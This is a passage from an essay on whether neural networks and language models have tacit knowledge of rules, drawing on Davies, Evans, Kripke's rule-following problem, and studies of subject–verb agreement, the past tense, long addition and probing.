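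A calculator could mislead an engineer in the same way. Suppose it looks up two-digit sums in a table and keeps the 3,645 entries that involve a carry on a separate chip. Cutting power to that chip would make the calculator fail on exactly those sums, even though no part of it performs a carry.

Davies's remedy was to look at what happens when the system's information changes instead of disappearing. If the speaker with the grid learns that "Fa" now means that Harry is bald, one cell changes. A speaker with a state for "a" could revise what "a" denotes, and all ten sentences containing "a" would be about Harry. If an engineer alters the carry component of a pocket calculator so that it adds 2 instead of 1, 3,645 answers become too large by ten. To get the same errors from the table, the engineer would have to rewrite 3,645 entries. Changing what a suspected mechanism contributes is therefore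 a better test than switching it off.

Revision can also distinguish theories that differ much less. Davies compared the word-by-word theory, which has 21 axioms, with a 20-axiom version that has no separate principle for combining words because each of its ten predicate axioms includes it. This difference gave his article its subtitle, "Can a Five Per Cent Difference Matter?" Suppose speakers began to use every sentence to talk about the past, so that "Fa" meant that John used to be bald. Someone with a single state for combining words could make this change in one step, but someone with the principle built into each predicate would need ten.

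Thornton doubts that this is enough. Davies wanted revision to tie the causal structure to the information, but he had no full account of what makes a process informational, and Thornton suspects that someone could invent a counterpart to the nutrient story. The grid might, for example, contain a device that rewrites the other nine cells in a row whenever one changes. Revising one sentence would then change ten, although the speaker still stored each separately. But the device would need time to act, so altering a cell while the speaker was interpreting a sentence would change the meaning of that sentence alone.

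### Common causes and meanings

Wright's complaint was different. He asked why we should say that the speaker tacitly knows that "a" denotes John, even if the evidence shows that one state helps the speaker understand all ten sentences about John. We could report that evidence by keeping the list of 100 meanings and adding that a single physical state is involved in understanding those ten sentences.

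Wright also noticed that Evans spoke of 20 states although the word-by-word theory has 21 axioms. Evans defined the states as dispositions to judge whole sentences. A speaker tacitly knows that "a" denotes John if, on hearing "a" with any predicate the speaker tacitly understands, the speaker is disposed to judge the sentence true just when John is as the predicate describes. Someone with this disposition can already combine words, so the remaining axiom, the principle of combination, needs no separate state. The definitions are also circular, because Evans explained tacit knowledge of names in terms of tacit knowledge of predicates, and the reverse. Wright granted that this circularity might be harmless in a description of how understanding works, but he held the definition of a disposition to a higher standard.

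Researchers who only want to predict the effects of an intervention can ignore the complaint about meaning, because the list plus a common cause predicts the same effects as an axiom about "a". The complaint matters more when researchers name what they have found. Finding one component behind 3,645 sums shows that those sums have a common cause, but to call the component a carry mechanism, researchers must also show that the signal it passes on stands for an extra ten.

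Wright himself proposed explaining speakers as we might explain homing pigeons. A theorist devises a program that would turn what the bird can sense into a direction of flight, and then asks how the bird's body embodies it. Wright saw no reason why each item in the program should match exactly one physical state. This view suits networks because each node takes part in many computations. But he admitted that philosophers still had to clarify what it is for a system to embody information.

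### Davies's three conditions

Davies turned to neural networks in *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990). ("Connectionist" is an older word for research that models the mind with such networks.) As Budding explains, Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule: semantic description, causal systematicity and syntactic structure.

Semantic description requires a system's inputs and outputs to stand for something. A calculator meets this condition because its keys and display stand for numbers, but a waterfall does not, no matter how regular the link between the water at its top and bottom. Budding thinks language models meet the condition easily, since words refer to things by convention.

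The main condition is causal systematicity, which requires a causal common factor behind all the cases that fall under a pattern. Budding illustrates this with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network is causally systematic if one process leads to "Paris" from every sentence about the Eiffel Tower and another leads to "Berlin" from every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate. If it has a separate process for each sentence, it has merely memorised them. Whether a network is causally systematic depends on the pattern in question. The same network might have one process for the Eiffel Tower and another for the Sacré-Cœur, but no single process for all the sights of Paris.

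Syntactic structure, which for Davies has nothing to do with grammar, concerns how an input engages the right mechanism. A vending machine cannot detect a coin's value directly, so it measures weight and diameter, which are the same for all coins of one type. Davies holds that inputs that fall under the same rule must likewise share a physical property that determines how the system processes them. Otherwise, nothing would engage the same mechanism each time.

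For some rules, the system has to compute this property itself. Nothing in the typed characters of "15 + 85" and "27 + 46" shows that these sums need a carry. An earlier stage has to combine the units digits and signal that their total is at least ten before a carry mechanism can respond.

### What a system can leave unwritten

None of these conditions requires the system to contain a statement of the rule. No system could apply all its rules by consulting statements of them, because it would need a rule for consulting statements, then a statement of that rule, and so on without end. At some point, the system must respond as it does because of how it is built, without consulting a statement.

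Fodor agreed that not every rule needs to be written down. In 1968 he compared the mind to a little man in the head who follows a manual, but he thought the manual's instructions ended in elementary operations of the nervous system. He and Zenon Pylyshyn made the point explicit in their 1988 attack on connectionism. They argued that a computer's program may be part of its wiring, but the symbols it works on must be explicit and structured. For example, a machine can be wired to infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold" without containing a written rule of inference, but its representation of the longer statement must have a separate part for "it is raining" that the machine can detach.

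So Davies and Fodor both allow the rule to go unwritten but require syntax in the states it applies to, for different reasons. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that thought is systematic: anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by supposing that the two thoughts have the same parts, arranged differently. Davies argued from the idea of tacit knowledge, on the grounds that a common mechanism must respond to something its inputs share. His requirement is weaker, because two inputs could set off the same mechanism without having parts that can be rearranged.

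Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn had wrongly assumed that connectionists do without structured representations, although many connectionists had tried to build them into networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn had challenged connectionists to explain systematic thought without merely building a conventional symbol system out of nodes. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), quite a few models had by then supposedly met this challenge, but it was generally unclear whether they did.

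That debate is easily confused with the one about tacit knowledge. Systematic thought is a pattern in what a system can do, while causal systematicity concerns the processes by which it does it. A network that had memorised both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would handle the pair as Fodor and Pylyshyn expect, but by two unrelated processes.

### The argument from "coffee"

*Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (Clark, 1990) describes how classical cognitive scientists commonly worked out a theory of an ability, such as a grammar, and then expected the actual processing to depend on explicit or tacit knowledge of that theory. Clark contrasted connectionist work with this approach. Davies went further and argued that networks with distributed representations cannot have tacit knowledge in the full sense.

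His argument relies on what the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky called the dimension shift in 1988. In a conventional program, the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs. In a distributed network, the pattern of activation for coffee depends on the context. Smolensky suggested taking the pattern for a cup of coffee and subtracting the pattern for an empty cup. The remainder includes features such as brown liquid touching porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee leaves a different remainder. The remainders share a family resemblance, but no single feature has to be present in all of them.

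A network tacitly knows that coffee contains caffeine only if a single mechanism helps produce the right answer in every context that mentions coffee. All those inputs would therefore need to share a property that activates the mechanism. But the network has one pattern for "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one for "a cup of coffee". Davies concluded that these patterns lack the common property, so different contexts may activate different processes, and the claim of tacit knowledge is at best approximately correct.

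An approximately correct claim can still be useful. If one mechanism produced the carry in 3,500 of the 3,645 sums that need it, an engineer who disabled that mechanism could predict most of the resulting errors. The engineer would be wrong about the other 145 sums and would not know in advance which ones they were.

The weak point in the argument is the step from a varying pattern to the absence of a common property. A node does not have to respond to the whole pattern. It responds to a weighted sum of the activations it receives, and this sum can be the same even if every single activation is different. Here is an invented example with three nodes:

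| Phrase | Activations of the three nodes | Sum of the first two |
|---|---|---|
| "drinking coffee" | 3, 1, 2 | 4 |
| "a cup of coffee" | 1, 3, 5 | 4 |
| "a cup of tea" | 1, 1, 5 | 2 |

None of the three nodes has the same activation for both phrases about coffee. But suppose a fourth node gives a weight of 1 to the first two nodes and 0 to the third, and becomes active when the weighted sum exceeds 3. It will be active for both phrases about coffee and inactive for the one about tea. The weighted sum is a physical property the coffee phrases share, and one of the simplest a network can use. The example shows that variation in activation patterns is not enough to rule out tacit knowledge, though not that real networks contain such nodes.

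Transformers give another reason to doubt that the argument applies everywhere. The token "coffee" starts with the same embedding in every sentence, apart from any adjustment for its position, and only later layers adapt it to the context. The inputs for a rule about a single word therefore share a pattern at the first layer. The argument is stronger when the rule is about a fact that people can express in many different words.

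### Whether nearness is enough

Budding accepts the conditions of semantic description and causal systematicity but relaxes the one about syntax. She proposes that inputs with similar meanings need not share an identical property, as long as their embeddings, treated as points in space, are close together. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, and training tends to give them similar embeddings. Budding describes the embedding layer as a "semantic categorizer" that guides similar inputs towards similar processing. She admits that it is difficult to confirm that these inputs follow identical pathways, and relies on indirect evidence, chiefly that edits to a fact in a language model tend to carry over to paraphrases.

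Nearness helps to explain how one mechanism could come to serve many inputs, but it does not guarantee that one does. In the example with three nodes, "a cup of coffee" is at a distance of 2 from "a cup of tea" and √(2² + 2² + 3²) = √17, or about 4.1, from "drinking coffee". Yet the node that responds to coffee groups "a cup of coffee" with "drinking coffee" and leaves out "a cup of tea". Whether inputs share a mechanism depends on the particular combination of activations that the next part of the network uses, and a measure of overall distance can hide that combination.

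The same problem is likely to arise in real networks. "Hot" and "cold" occur in much the same contexts, so their embeddings are often close together, but a rule about temperature has to treat them as opposites. Carrying in addition poses a similar problem. The sums 14 + 85 and 15 + 85 contain almost the same numbers, but only 15 + 85 needs a carry. The sum 27 + 46 also needs one, though its numbers are quite different. A network that processed sums alike because their numbers were close in size would group them wrongly for carrying.

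A network's responses to inputs that lie close together could also have separate causes. Suppose a network has stored 50 sentences about the Eiffel Tower and answers any new sentence by copying the answer of the nearest stored one. It will handle most paraphrases correctly, but through 50 processes that each cover a small region. Disabling one would leave the other 49 regions intact. All the sentences satisfy Budding's condition, but the network is not causally systematic with respect to them.

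Some earlier connectionists explained how networks generalise by assuming that words of the same class have similar representations before the network learns the task. Phillips argued in *Constituent similarity and systematicity* that this assumption cannot account for systematicity in general. His argument concerns standard feedforward and recurrent networks, which lack a transformer's attention mechanism, so it does not refute Budding. But it is a good reason not to treat similar representations as a sufficient explanation.

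Budding is right that Davies did not show that language models must lack tacit knowledge. But she goes too far in calling her condition "functionally equivalent" to his, because his requires a property that engages a single mechanism, and mere closeness may not engage one. Her account also keeps causal systematicity as a separate condition, so the case that any particular network has tacit knowledge depends on experiments that look for a common cause.

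### Explanations as claims of tacit knowledge

In a 2022 paper, *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge*, Nardi Lam had already argued, as Budding reports, that people who try to explain AI systems should aim to identify and describe tacit knowledge. On this view, an explanation expresses a rule, such as "if there is snow in the picture, answer 'wolf'", and it describes the inside of the system only if researchers can locate the rule there.

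Lam's standard is demanding. One popular way to explain a network's decision is to vary the input slightly, record how the output changes and fit a simple rule to the results. The rule may predict the network's output well for similar inputs, but by Lam's standard this does not show that the network tacitly knows the rule. Researchers would also have to find components inside the network that they can interpret and connect with the rule.

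Talk of "locating" a rule can be misleading, because a mechanism may be spread over many layers. Davies's requirement of a common cause avoids this difficulty. Budding objects that Lam did not show that neural networks can have tacit knowledge in the first place.

### Whether tacit knowledge is knowledge

Even a network that meets all of Davies's conditions may not know anything in the ordinary sense. Stephen Stich pointed out in 1971 that someone who knows a fact has commonly been aware of it and will normally state it if asked. More basically, the person can understand a sentence that expresses it. Most English speakers fail these tests for most rules of grammar, because linguists state the rules with technical concepts that ordinary speakers lack.

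Evans had another objection, based on the many ways a belief can be used. Wright illustrates it with a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. We might say the rat believes the food is poisonous, but this "belief" only leads it to avoid the food. A person with the same belief might keep the food away from the family or eat a little each day to build up resistance, depending on their other beliefs and desires. A speaker's state for "a" is more like the rat's, since it is used only in speaking and understanding sentences. In a passage that Thornton quotes, Evans calls such a state "inferentially insulated" from the speaker's other thoughts and beliefs. He kept using the phrase "tacit knowledge", but denied that it refers to ordinary knowledge.

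One reply, which Thomas Nagel suggested in 1969, is that speakers can often recognise a rule "from the inside" when someone states it, much as a patient in psychoanalysis may come to recognise an unconscious motive. Stich doubted that this would work for rules as abstract as those that linguists propose. John Campbell replied that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowing the plot of *Bleak House*, also has few uses. Wright answered that, however few the uses, what we do with that knowledge still varies with what else we believe and want, whereas nobody has described a desire that would lead a speaker to use an axiom about "a" differently.

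Waights Hickman, in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, rejects the premise that this knowledge is isolated from reasoning. On this account, speakers have rational access to semantic facts and principles, so their knowledge is implicit rather than tacit. The claim is easier to accept for whole sentences than for the axioms behind them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Ernest LePore in which Cinderella hears "It's almost midnight!" and starts to run. To make sense of this, we have to suppose that she knows what the sentence means and wants to be home by midnight, but we don't have to suppose that she knows a principle for combining its words.

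Thornton accepts that evidence about learning, loss and revision can narrow down which theory matches a speaker's inner structure. He argues that the structure is still not knowledge, because it has no connection with the speaker's reasons, justification or concepts. That seems right, since a more detailed causal account does not supply any of these. Budding leaves the dispute aside and uses "tacit knowledge" for its role in explaining behaviour, which is reasonable as long as nobody draws conclusions that follow only from ordinary knowledge.

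One such inference would be that a network can use a rule for any purpose. A person who knows how to carry can add two numbers, check a friend's sum and explain why 15 + 85 ends in two zeros. A network might have a single mechanism that carries in every two-digit addition, but not use it when a prompt asks whether somebody else's answer is correct. Researchers who found the mechanism by studying addition would have to test separately whether the network also uses it to check answers.

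## Testing behaviour against rival rules

A test of a network's behaviour can only distinguish between rules that give different outputs for the inputs tested. So it is best to write down the rule in question, and some rivals that agree with it on every case seen so far, before choosing the inputs.

For example, a rival rule that never carries from the units to the tens gives the same answer as addition on 4,455 of the 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers. If a network has answered ten of those correctly, the next test should be a sum that needs that carry.

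A large random test can fail to rule out narrower rivals. The network that fails to carry only when both units digits are 8 or both are 9 is 98% accurate, so it would pass a test of 100 random sums about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). A tester who has thought of this rival needs only two sums, such as 18 + 28 and 19 + 29.

### Kripke's sceptic

The philosopher Saul Kripke made a deeper problem out of such rivals in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined a person who has never added a number as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" the person has always meant a different function, "quus":

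- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

All the person's past sums fit quus as well as addition, and if the person meant quus, the answer should be 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic grants the person perfect knowledge of their own past behaviour and state of mind. The sceptic then asks what fact made it true that they meant addition. Better evidence would not solve this problem, because Kripke is asking what would make the claim true. Remembering an instruction such as "count the two heaps together" does not help either, because the sceptic can propose an odd meaning for "count" too.

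Kripke thought the sceptic's suggestion was crazy but not logically impossible. He was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he endorsed neither the argument nor the solution he drew from Wittgenstein.

### Which rivals an input can expose

Someone testing a network can distinguish addition from quus by entering 68 + 57. But if the largest number in the test is N, results that fit addition also fit a version of quus that departs from it only above N. Testing larger numbers can eliminate any one such version, but there is always another with a higher threshold.

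Testing can never rule out some rival rules. A network accepts only a limited length of input, so no test can show whether it is computing addition or a function that differs from addition only for numbers too long to fit. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to predict the network's answers, because the network will never answer those sums.

Rival procedures for the same function are harder to tell apart. Carrying and counting up give the same sum for every pair of numbers, just as Quine's two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so the answers alone can't distinguish them. Timing and mistakes sometimes can, but a network that always runs the same number of layers and makes no mistakes provides neither kind of evidence.

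### Dispositions, simplicity and shared practice

The most widely discussed reply to Kripke is that a person means addition if they are disposed to answer with the sum. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a person can likewise be disposed to answer 125 before anyone has asked for 68 + 57. This reply seems to suit networks well, since anyone with a copy of a network can run it on any input it can accept.

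Kripke objected that our dispositions are finite, while addition covers infinitely many numbers. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass is disposed to break even on Alpha Centauri, although it could never get there. Paul Boghossian replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the glass would be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add large enough numbers. Similarly, a network with room for longer inputs would be a different network.

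Mistakes cause more trouble for the view that dispositions fix what a person means. If Smith always answers 28 to 19 + 19, we want to say that Smith adds badly, but on this view Smith is correctly following a rule for adding without carrying. Jared Warren proposes to count only a person's stable dispositions in normal conditions, such as when they are sober and rested. This deals with occasional slips. The encyclopedia entry questions whether anyone can describe conditions that exclude every quus-like function without assuming that the person means addition. A network that never carries will also fail to carry in normal conditions.

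Kripke's remaining objection is that a disposition concerns what someone will say, whereas a rule concerns what they should say. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, explains this as the familiar fact that meaningful words have conditions of correct use. If "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and incorrectly to others. For a network, we usually take the standard of correctness from the people who built it or use it. Kripke similarly said that what counts as a breakdown in a machine depends on what its designer intended.

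Another reply appeals to simplicity. David Lewis argued that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas quadding means doing something different. James Shaw holds that we mean addition because it is the most regular and uniform continuation of our clearly good answers. Crispin Wright objected that we know what we mean without inferring it from the best explanation of our past behaviour. This objection matters little for networks, because an engineer has to infer the network's rule anyway. But an engineer who prefers the simpler rule is assuming that training tends to produce it, which may be false.

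The solution that Kripke drew from Wittgenstein gives up the search for a fact about the individual. We may say that Jones means addition if Jones's answers agree with the community's often enough and are not bizarre when they differ. On some versions of this view, following a rule requires taking part in a practice where others can challenge your answers and hold you responsible for them. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies this to language models and concludes that no fact about an isolated system, however capable, can give it that standing. (Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could.)

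If Fenoglio is right that inner structure is not enough for following a rule, even a network with a perfect mechanism for carrying would not follow the rule for carrying. But it would still be worth asking whether the network has that mechanism. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) observe in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* that a practice fixes which answers count as correct but doesn't reveal what capacity produces them.

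### Agreement with the wrong noun

The rivals that matter in practice are usually more ordinary than quus. One rival to the rule for subject–verb agreement makes the verb agree with the most recent noun. Both rules give the right verb in most sentences, but in "the keys to the cabinet are missing" the rival gives "is", because "cabinet" is singular. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" in this sentence an attractor.

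Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested these rules on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word. They trained it on about 121,500 sentences from Wikipedia to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong in 0.83% of more than a million test cases. But a version given only the nouns was right about 95% of the time, so most of the sentences were easy and the low error rate isn't decisive.

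When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the network was wrong about 6% of the time, rising to 17.6% with four attractors. The most-recent-noun rule would have been wrong every time, so the network was not following it. However, the network relied heavily on small grammatical words to find the subject. It was wrong 25% of the time in sentences that leave out "that", such as "The landmarks this article lists here are", compared with 9.9% when "that" was included.

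Linzen and colleagues also tried a network trained only to predict the next word, and it did worse than chance on the harder cases. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), however, describes later LSTMs, also trained this way, that were highly accurate in four languages. The language models in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) scored at least 90% on 115 of 128 sentence templates, which covered agreement and other constructions in fifteen languages.

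Transformers still have some trouble with attractors, but so do people. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) found that transformers reliably predict the human effects when the attractor is in a phrase such as "to the cabinet". If we think people know the rule despite these errors, similar errors are weak evidence that a network does not know it.

Scores for separate conditions can show which rival rule a network's behaviour resembles. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed small language models through training. Early on, the models almost always gave "is" a higher probability than "are", whatever the subject, because "is" is more common. Then they began to match the verb to the noun just before it. They got better at plural subjects followed directly by a verb, and worse at singular subjects with a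 plural noun between subject and verb. Finally, they improved in every condition. Most of these changes were not visible in the average score, which changed little at first and then rose.

### Withholding the deciding cases

A model trained on ordinary text may have seen many sentences that favour the right rule. To find out which rule a network prefers without such help, researchers can remove the deciding cases from the training data. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, did this with small transformers. One of their tasks was to turn statements into questions:

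| Statement | Move the main clause's auxiliary verb | Move the first auxiliary verb |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? |

The training data included question versions only of statements like the first, for which both rules work. It included statements like the second only as sentences to copy, so the networks were exposed to their structure but never to the corresponding questions. On a test of these withheld questions, a network following the main-clause rule would score 100%, and one following the first-auxiliary rule would score 0%.

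Ahuja and colleagues compared five training methods on five tasks, with five runs of each. Almost all the networks were nearly perfect on new examples like those in training. On cases where the rival rules give different answers, only the networks trained to predict every word in the sequence did well on all five tasks. They averaged about 75% on English questions and on changing verbs from past to present tense, and more on the other three tasks. On every task, at least one of these networks scored 100% and others scored lower. The same method and data can therefore produce networks that generalise differently, so a claim about one may be false of another.

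These results also complicate the appeal to simplicity. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that using phrase structure throughout may be simpler for a network that has to predict the whole sentence, even though moving the first auxiliary looks like the simpler rule. On their agreement task, they compared grammars by how simple they were and how well they fitted the data. The networks tended to learn the structural rule when the structural grammar did better, and failed to learn it in a case where the word-order grammar did better.

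A low score does not show that a network lacks the better rule. Partway through training, one network chose the right auxiliary in only 30% of the cases where the rival rules give different answers. When researchers switched off some of its attention components, it scored 100% on those cases. When they switched off a different set, it scored 0% but still handled the familiar sentences perfectly.

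Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, ruled out another rival explanation, that a model only remembers which verbs appear near each noun. They added two invented nouns to Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts pictures as well as text, and trained only the embeddings of these nouns. Both nouns had the same captions, so the model could tell which was plural only from the pictures, which showed either one creature or several. On 2,800 pairs of test sentences, the model chose the right verb more often than chance, even after three attractors. It did worse than with real nouns, but it could not have learned the right verbs from the captions.

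### The past tense and the case for analogy

The dispute over whether a network needs rules to behave lawfully goes back to 1986, when David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to turn the sound of an English verb into the sound of its past tense. The network had no component for the rule "add -ed". They started with ten common verbs, mostly irregular, and then added 410 others, mostly regular. The network learned most of the verbs and went through a stage of errors such as "comed", as children do. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that lawful behaviour could come from "a mechanism in which there is no explicit representation of the rule".

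In 1988, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince cited the network's other errors as evidence that it had not learned the rule. It produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail" and "squakt" for "squat". For some new verbs it produced no clear past tense, whereas someone who knows the rule can add -ed to any unfamiliar verb. Because the network received only sounds, it also could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses. Its childlike errors appeared when the researchers suddenly switched its training from mostly irregular to mostly regular verbs, so the training schedule may have caused them.

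These were good objections to that network, but some of its failures came from the way it encoded sounds. In 2018, Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell showed that a newer network, which reads and writes words as sequences, overcame most of the objections. A year later, Maria Corkery and colleagues found that the newer network's agreement with people about invented verbs varied between training runs. Even when they combined many runs, the results matched people less well than an older program that learns explicit rules.

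A network that gets every regular verb right may be applying a rule or copying the pattern of similar verbs. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) therefore looks at a less regular pattern, the use of -ity or -ness to turn English adjectives into nouns. Adjectives ending in -able usually take -ity, as in "availability", and those in -ish take -ness, as in "selfishness". Adjectives ending in -ive or -ous vary between the two.

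Hofmann and colleagues invented 50 adjectives for each of these four endings and recorded which noun the language model GPT-J preferred. They compared its choices with those of two programs fitted to the same training data: a rule program, which learns rules about endings, and an analogy program, which stores examples and chooses the form used by the most similar ones. For -able and -ish, the two programs matched GPT-J equally well. For -ous, the best version of the analogy program matched 70.3% of GPT-J's choices and the best version of the rule program matched 65.7%. For -ive, the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

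For the invented word "pepulative", the rule program applies a rule for words ending in -tive and chooses -ity. The version of the analogy program that gives common words more weight chooses -ness, largely because "manipulativeness" is much more frequent than "manipulativity". GPT-J also chose -ness.

GPT-J was also more confident about common nouns than rare ones, even for the endings that almost always take -ness. Hofmann and colleagues argue that a rule would form these nouns afresh each time, so frequency should make no difference. The finding counts against a rule that works alone, but GPT-J could apply a rule and also remember common words, so their conclusion that it uses no rule for any of the endings is too strong. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) interprets a similar result in this way, reporting that verb agreement in BERT, another language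 model, is consistent with a system that generally applies the rule but has trouble with rare words and strong expectations from training. The analogy program also failed to predict about 30% of GPT-J's choices for the variable endings, so neither program fully explains what GPT-J does.

### Adding numbers longer than those in training

Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's argument to language models. The training data correspond to the sums a person has already done. A model's success on those data, or on any finite set of new examples, does not establish which rule it will follow elsewhere, however well it does. They propose testing two abilities they think are necessary for going beyond the examples: abstraction, which replaces particular values with variables, and recursion, which applies a procedure repeatedly to its own output.

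Testing for abstraction or recursion would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic, because any such test is also a finite set of examples. The proposal is better understood as a way to choose inputs on which likely rival rules give different outputs.

For addition, the obvious choice is longer numbers. Barman and colleagues trained several small language models on 50,000 sums each and tested them on longer ones, counting an answer as correct only if every digit was right:

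| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct up to that length | Correct with 1–2 more digits | Correct with 3–4 more digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with marked digit positions | 20 digits | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |

The collapse could mean that the models never learned addition, or that they learned it but could not carry it out on longer numbers. In one version of the second explanation, Llama-3.2-1B knew the school method but made random slips, equally often in every column. If its sums within the trained range averaged ten columns, its score of 94.44% would mean a slip in about 0.57% of columns. It should then have got 17-column sums right about 91% of the time (0.9943¹⁷ ≈ 0.91). It got almost none right, so occasional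 slips cannot explain the collapse.

But the models may have had trouble keeping track of the digits. The model in the last row of the table received extra information about each digit's position in its number, which makes it easier to line up the columns but includes nothing about carrying. This information raised the score on slightly longer sums from zero to 72.85%. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't separate the ability to represent longer numbers from the ability to apply addition to them.

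Even this improvement does not show that the ordinary model knew the rule all along, because the model given the positions during training may have learned a rule that the ordinary one never did. To show that a model has a rule it cannot carry out, researchers would need to help that same model without retraining it, or find the mechanism inside it. A mechanism that works only up to 15 digits could still be tacit knowledge of a rule for sums up to that length, which is one reason to state the range in the claim.

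### Word problems with the same formula

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues separated finding a rule from carrying it out. They paired each of 214 school word problems with one that had the same structure but a different story and numbers. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In its partner, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. The formula for both is (a − b − c)d, which gives $18 for Janet and $3,485 for the laboratory.

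Each model solved the second problem of the pair directly. Separately, it wrote a formula for the first problem, using letters that the researchers had assigned to the quantities, and then applied that formula to the second. Two versions of Qwen3 scored almost the same when they solved the problems directly, with 91.6% for the larger and 90.2% for the smaller. The gap was much wider when they had to write and apply a formula, with 86.9% for the larger and 72.0% for the smaller.

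The researchers then increased the numbers in the second problem until the largest had 13 digits. The larger Qwen3 model's score for applying its formula fell from 86.9% to 43.5%. It wrote a correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems in both conditions, and with a correct formula it got 181 answers right with the original numbers but only 90 with the large ones. So most of the additional errors occurred after the model had found the right formula. This is good evidence of a failure to carry out a rule, though it leaves open how the model multiplies. (The researchers had switched off the model's extended reasoning and limited the length of its answers, so these scores are not a guide to what the strongest current models can do.)

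Correct answers can mislead as much as wrong ones. Barman and colleagues gave models a written procedure for adding two numbers column by column and asked them to record every step. The larger Qwen3 model got 90% of five-digit sums right, but only 24 of the 90 correct answers came with correct steps. Across all lengths, it recorded the correct carry in only 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same digit. It must have obtained most of its correct sums by some means other than the written procedure. The answers alone would not show this, because the model got 39% of 35-digit sums right, roughly in line with the 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% expected from following the procedure with occasional slips on numbers seven times as long.

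### What behaviour can settle

If the range is small, behaviour can fully establish whether a network conforms to a rule. We can test a network on all 8,100 sums of two-digit numbers. If it gets every sum right, and always gives the same answer to the same input, it conforms to addition over that range. For a larger range, we can test a random sample. If the network makes no mistakes in 3,000 random sums, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1% for sums drawn in the same way. That is enough for an instrumental ascription about the same mix of sums.

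Behavioural tests for tacit knowledge mainly rule out rival explanations. The LSTM's success with attractors showed that it was not simply following the most recent noun, but did not show that one mechanism handled all the cases. Failures can count against tacit knowledge only to the extent that the tester can exclude other causes, such as the network losing track of the digits.

On the practice view, no test score could show that a network follows a rule, because that depends on whether the network takes part in a practice of correction. A test can still show whether its answers would count as correct in that practice.

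## Testing whether one internal cause serves all the cases

A language model that gives "the keys to the cabinet" a plural verb, and does equally well with a thousand other subjects, may use one mechanism for agreement or many. Its answers can't show which, so researchers look inside the network for a state that encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, then alter that state to see what depends on it.

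### Reading a state with a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a network's activations distinguish singular nouns from plural ones. We run the network on a few thousand sentences, save one layer's activations at each noun, and label each list of activations "singular" or "plural". Then we train a probe on some of these lists. The probe is usually a weighted sum of the activations with a cut-off, and training adjusts the weights until the sum falls on the right side of the cut-off as often as possible. Finally, we test the probe on the lists we held back.

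Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, did this with BERT, which fills in a hidden word using the words on both sides of it. In every layer, their probes recovered nearly all the information about grammatical number at nouns. At a hidden verb, the probes recovered none from the initial embedding, which is the same for every hidden word, but nearly all of it by the middle layers.

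A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, or even that the network computed it. A network might have ten nodes for the units digit of the first number, one for each possible digit, and ten more for the units digit of the second. A probe could give each node a weight equal to its digit and report a carry whenever the total reaches 10. For 15 + 85, it would add 5 and 5 and report a carry. The probe would be right about all 8,100 sums of two-digit numbers, even if nothing in the network added the units digits.

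### Checking how much work the probe does

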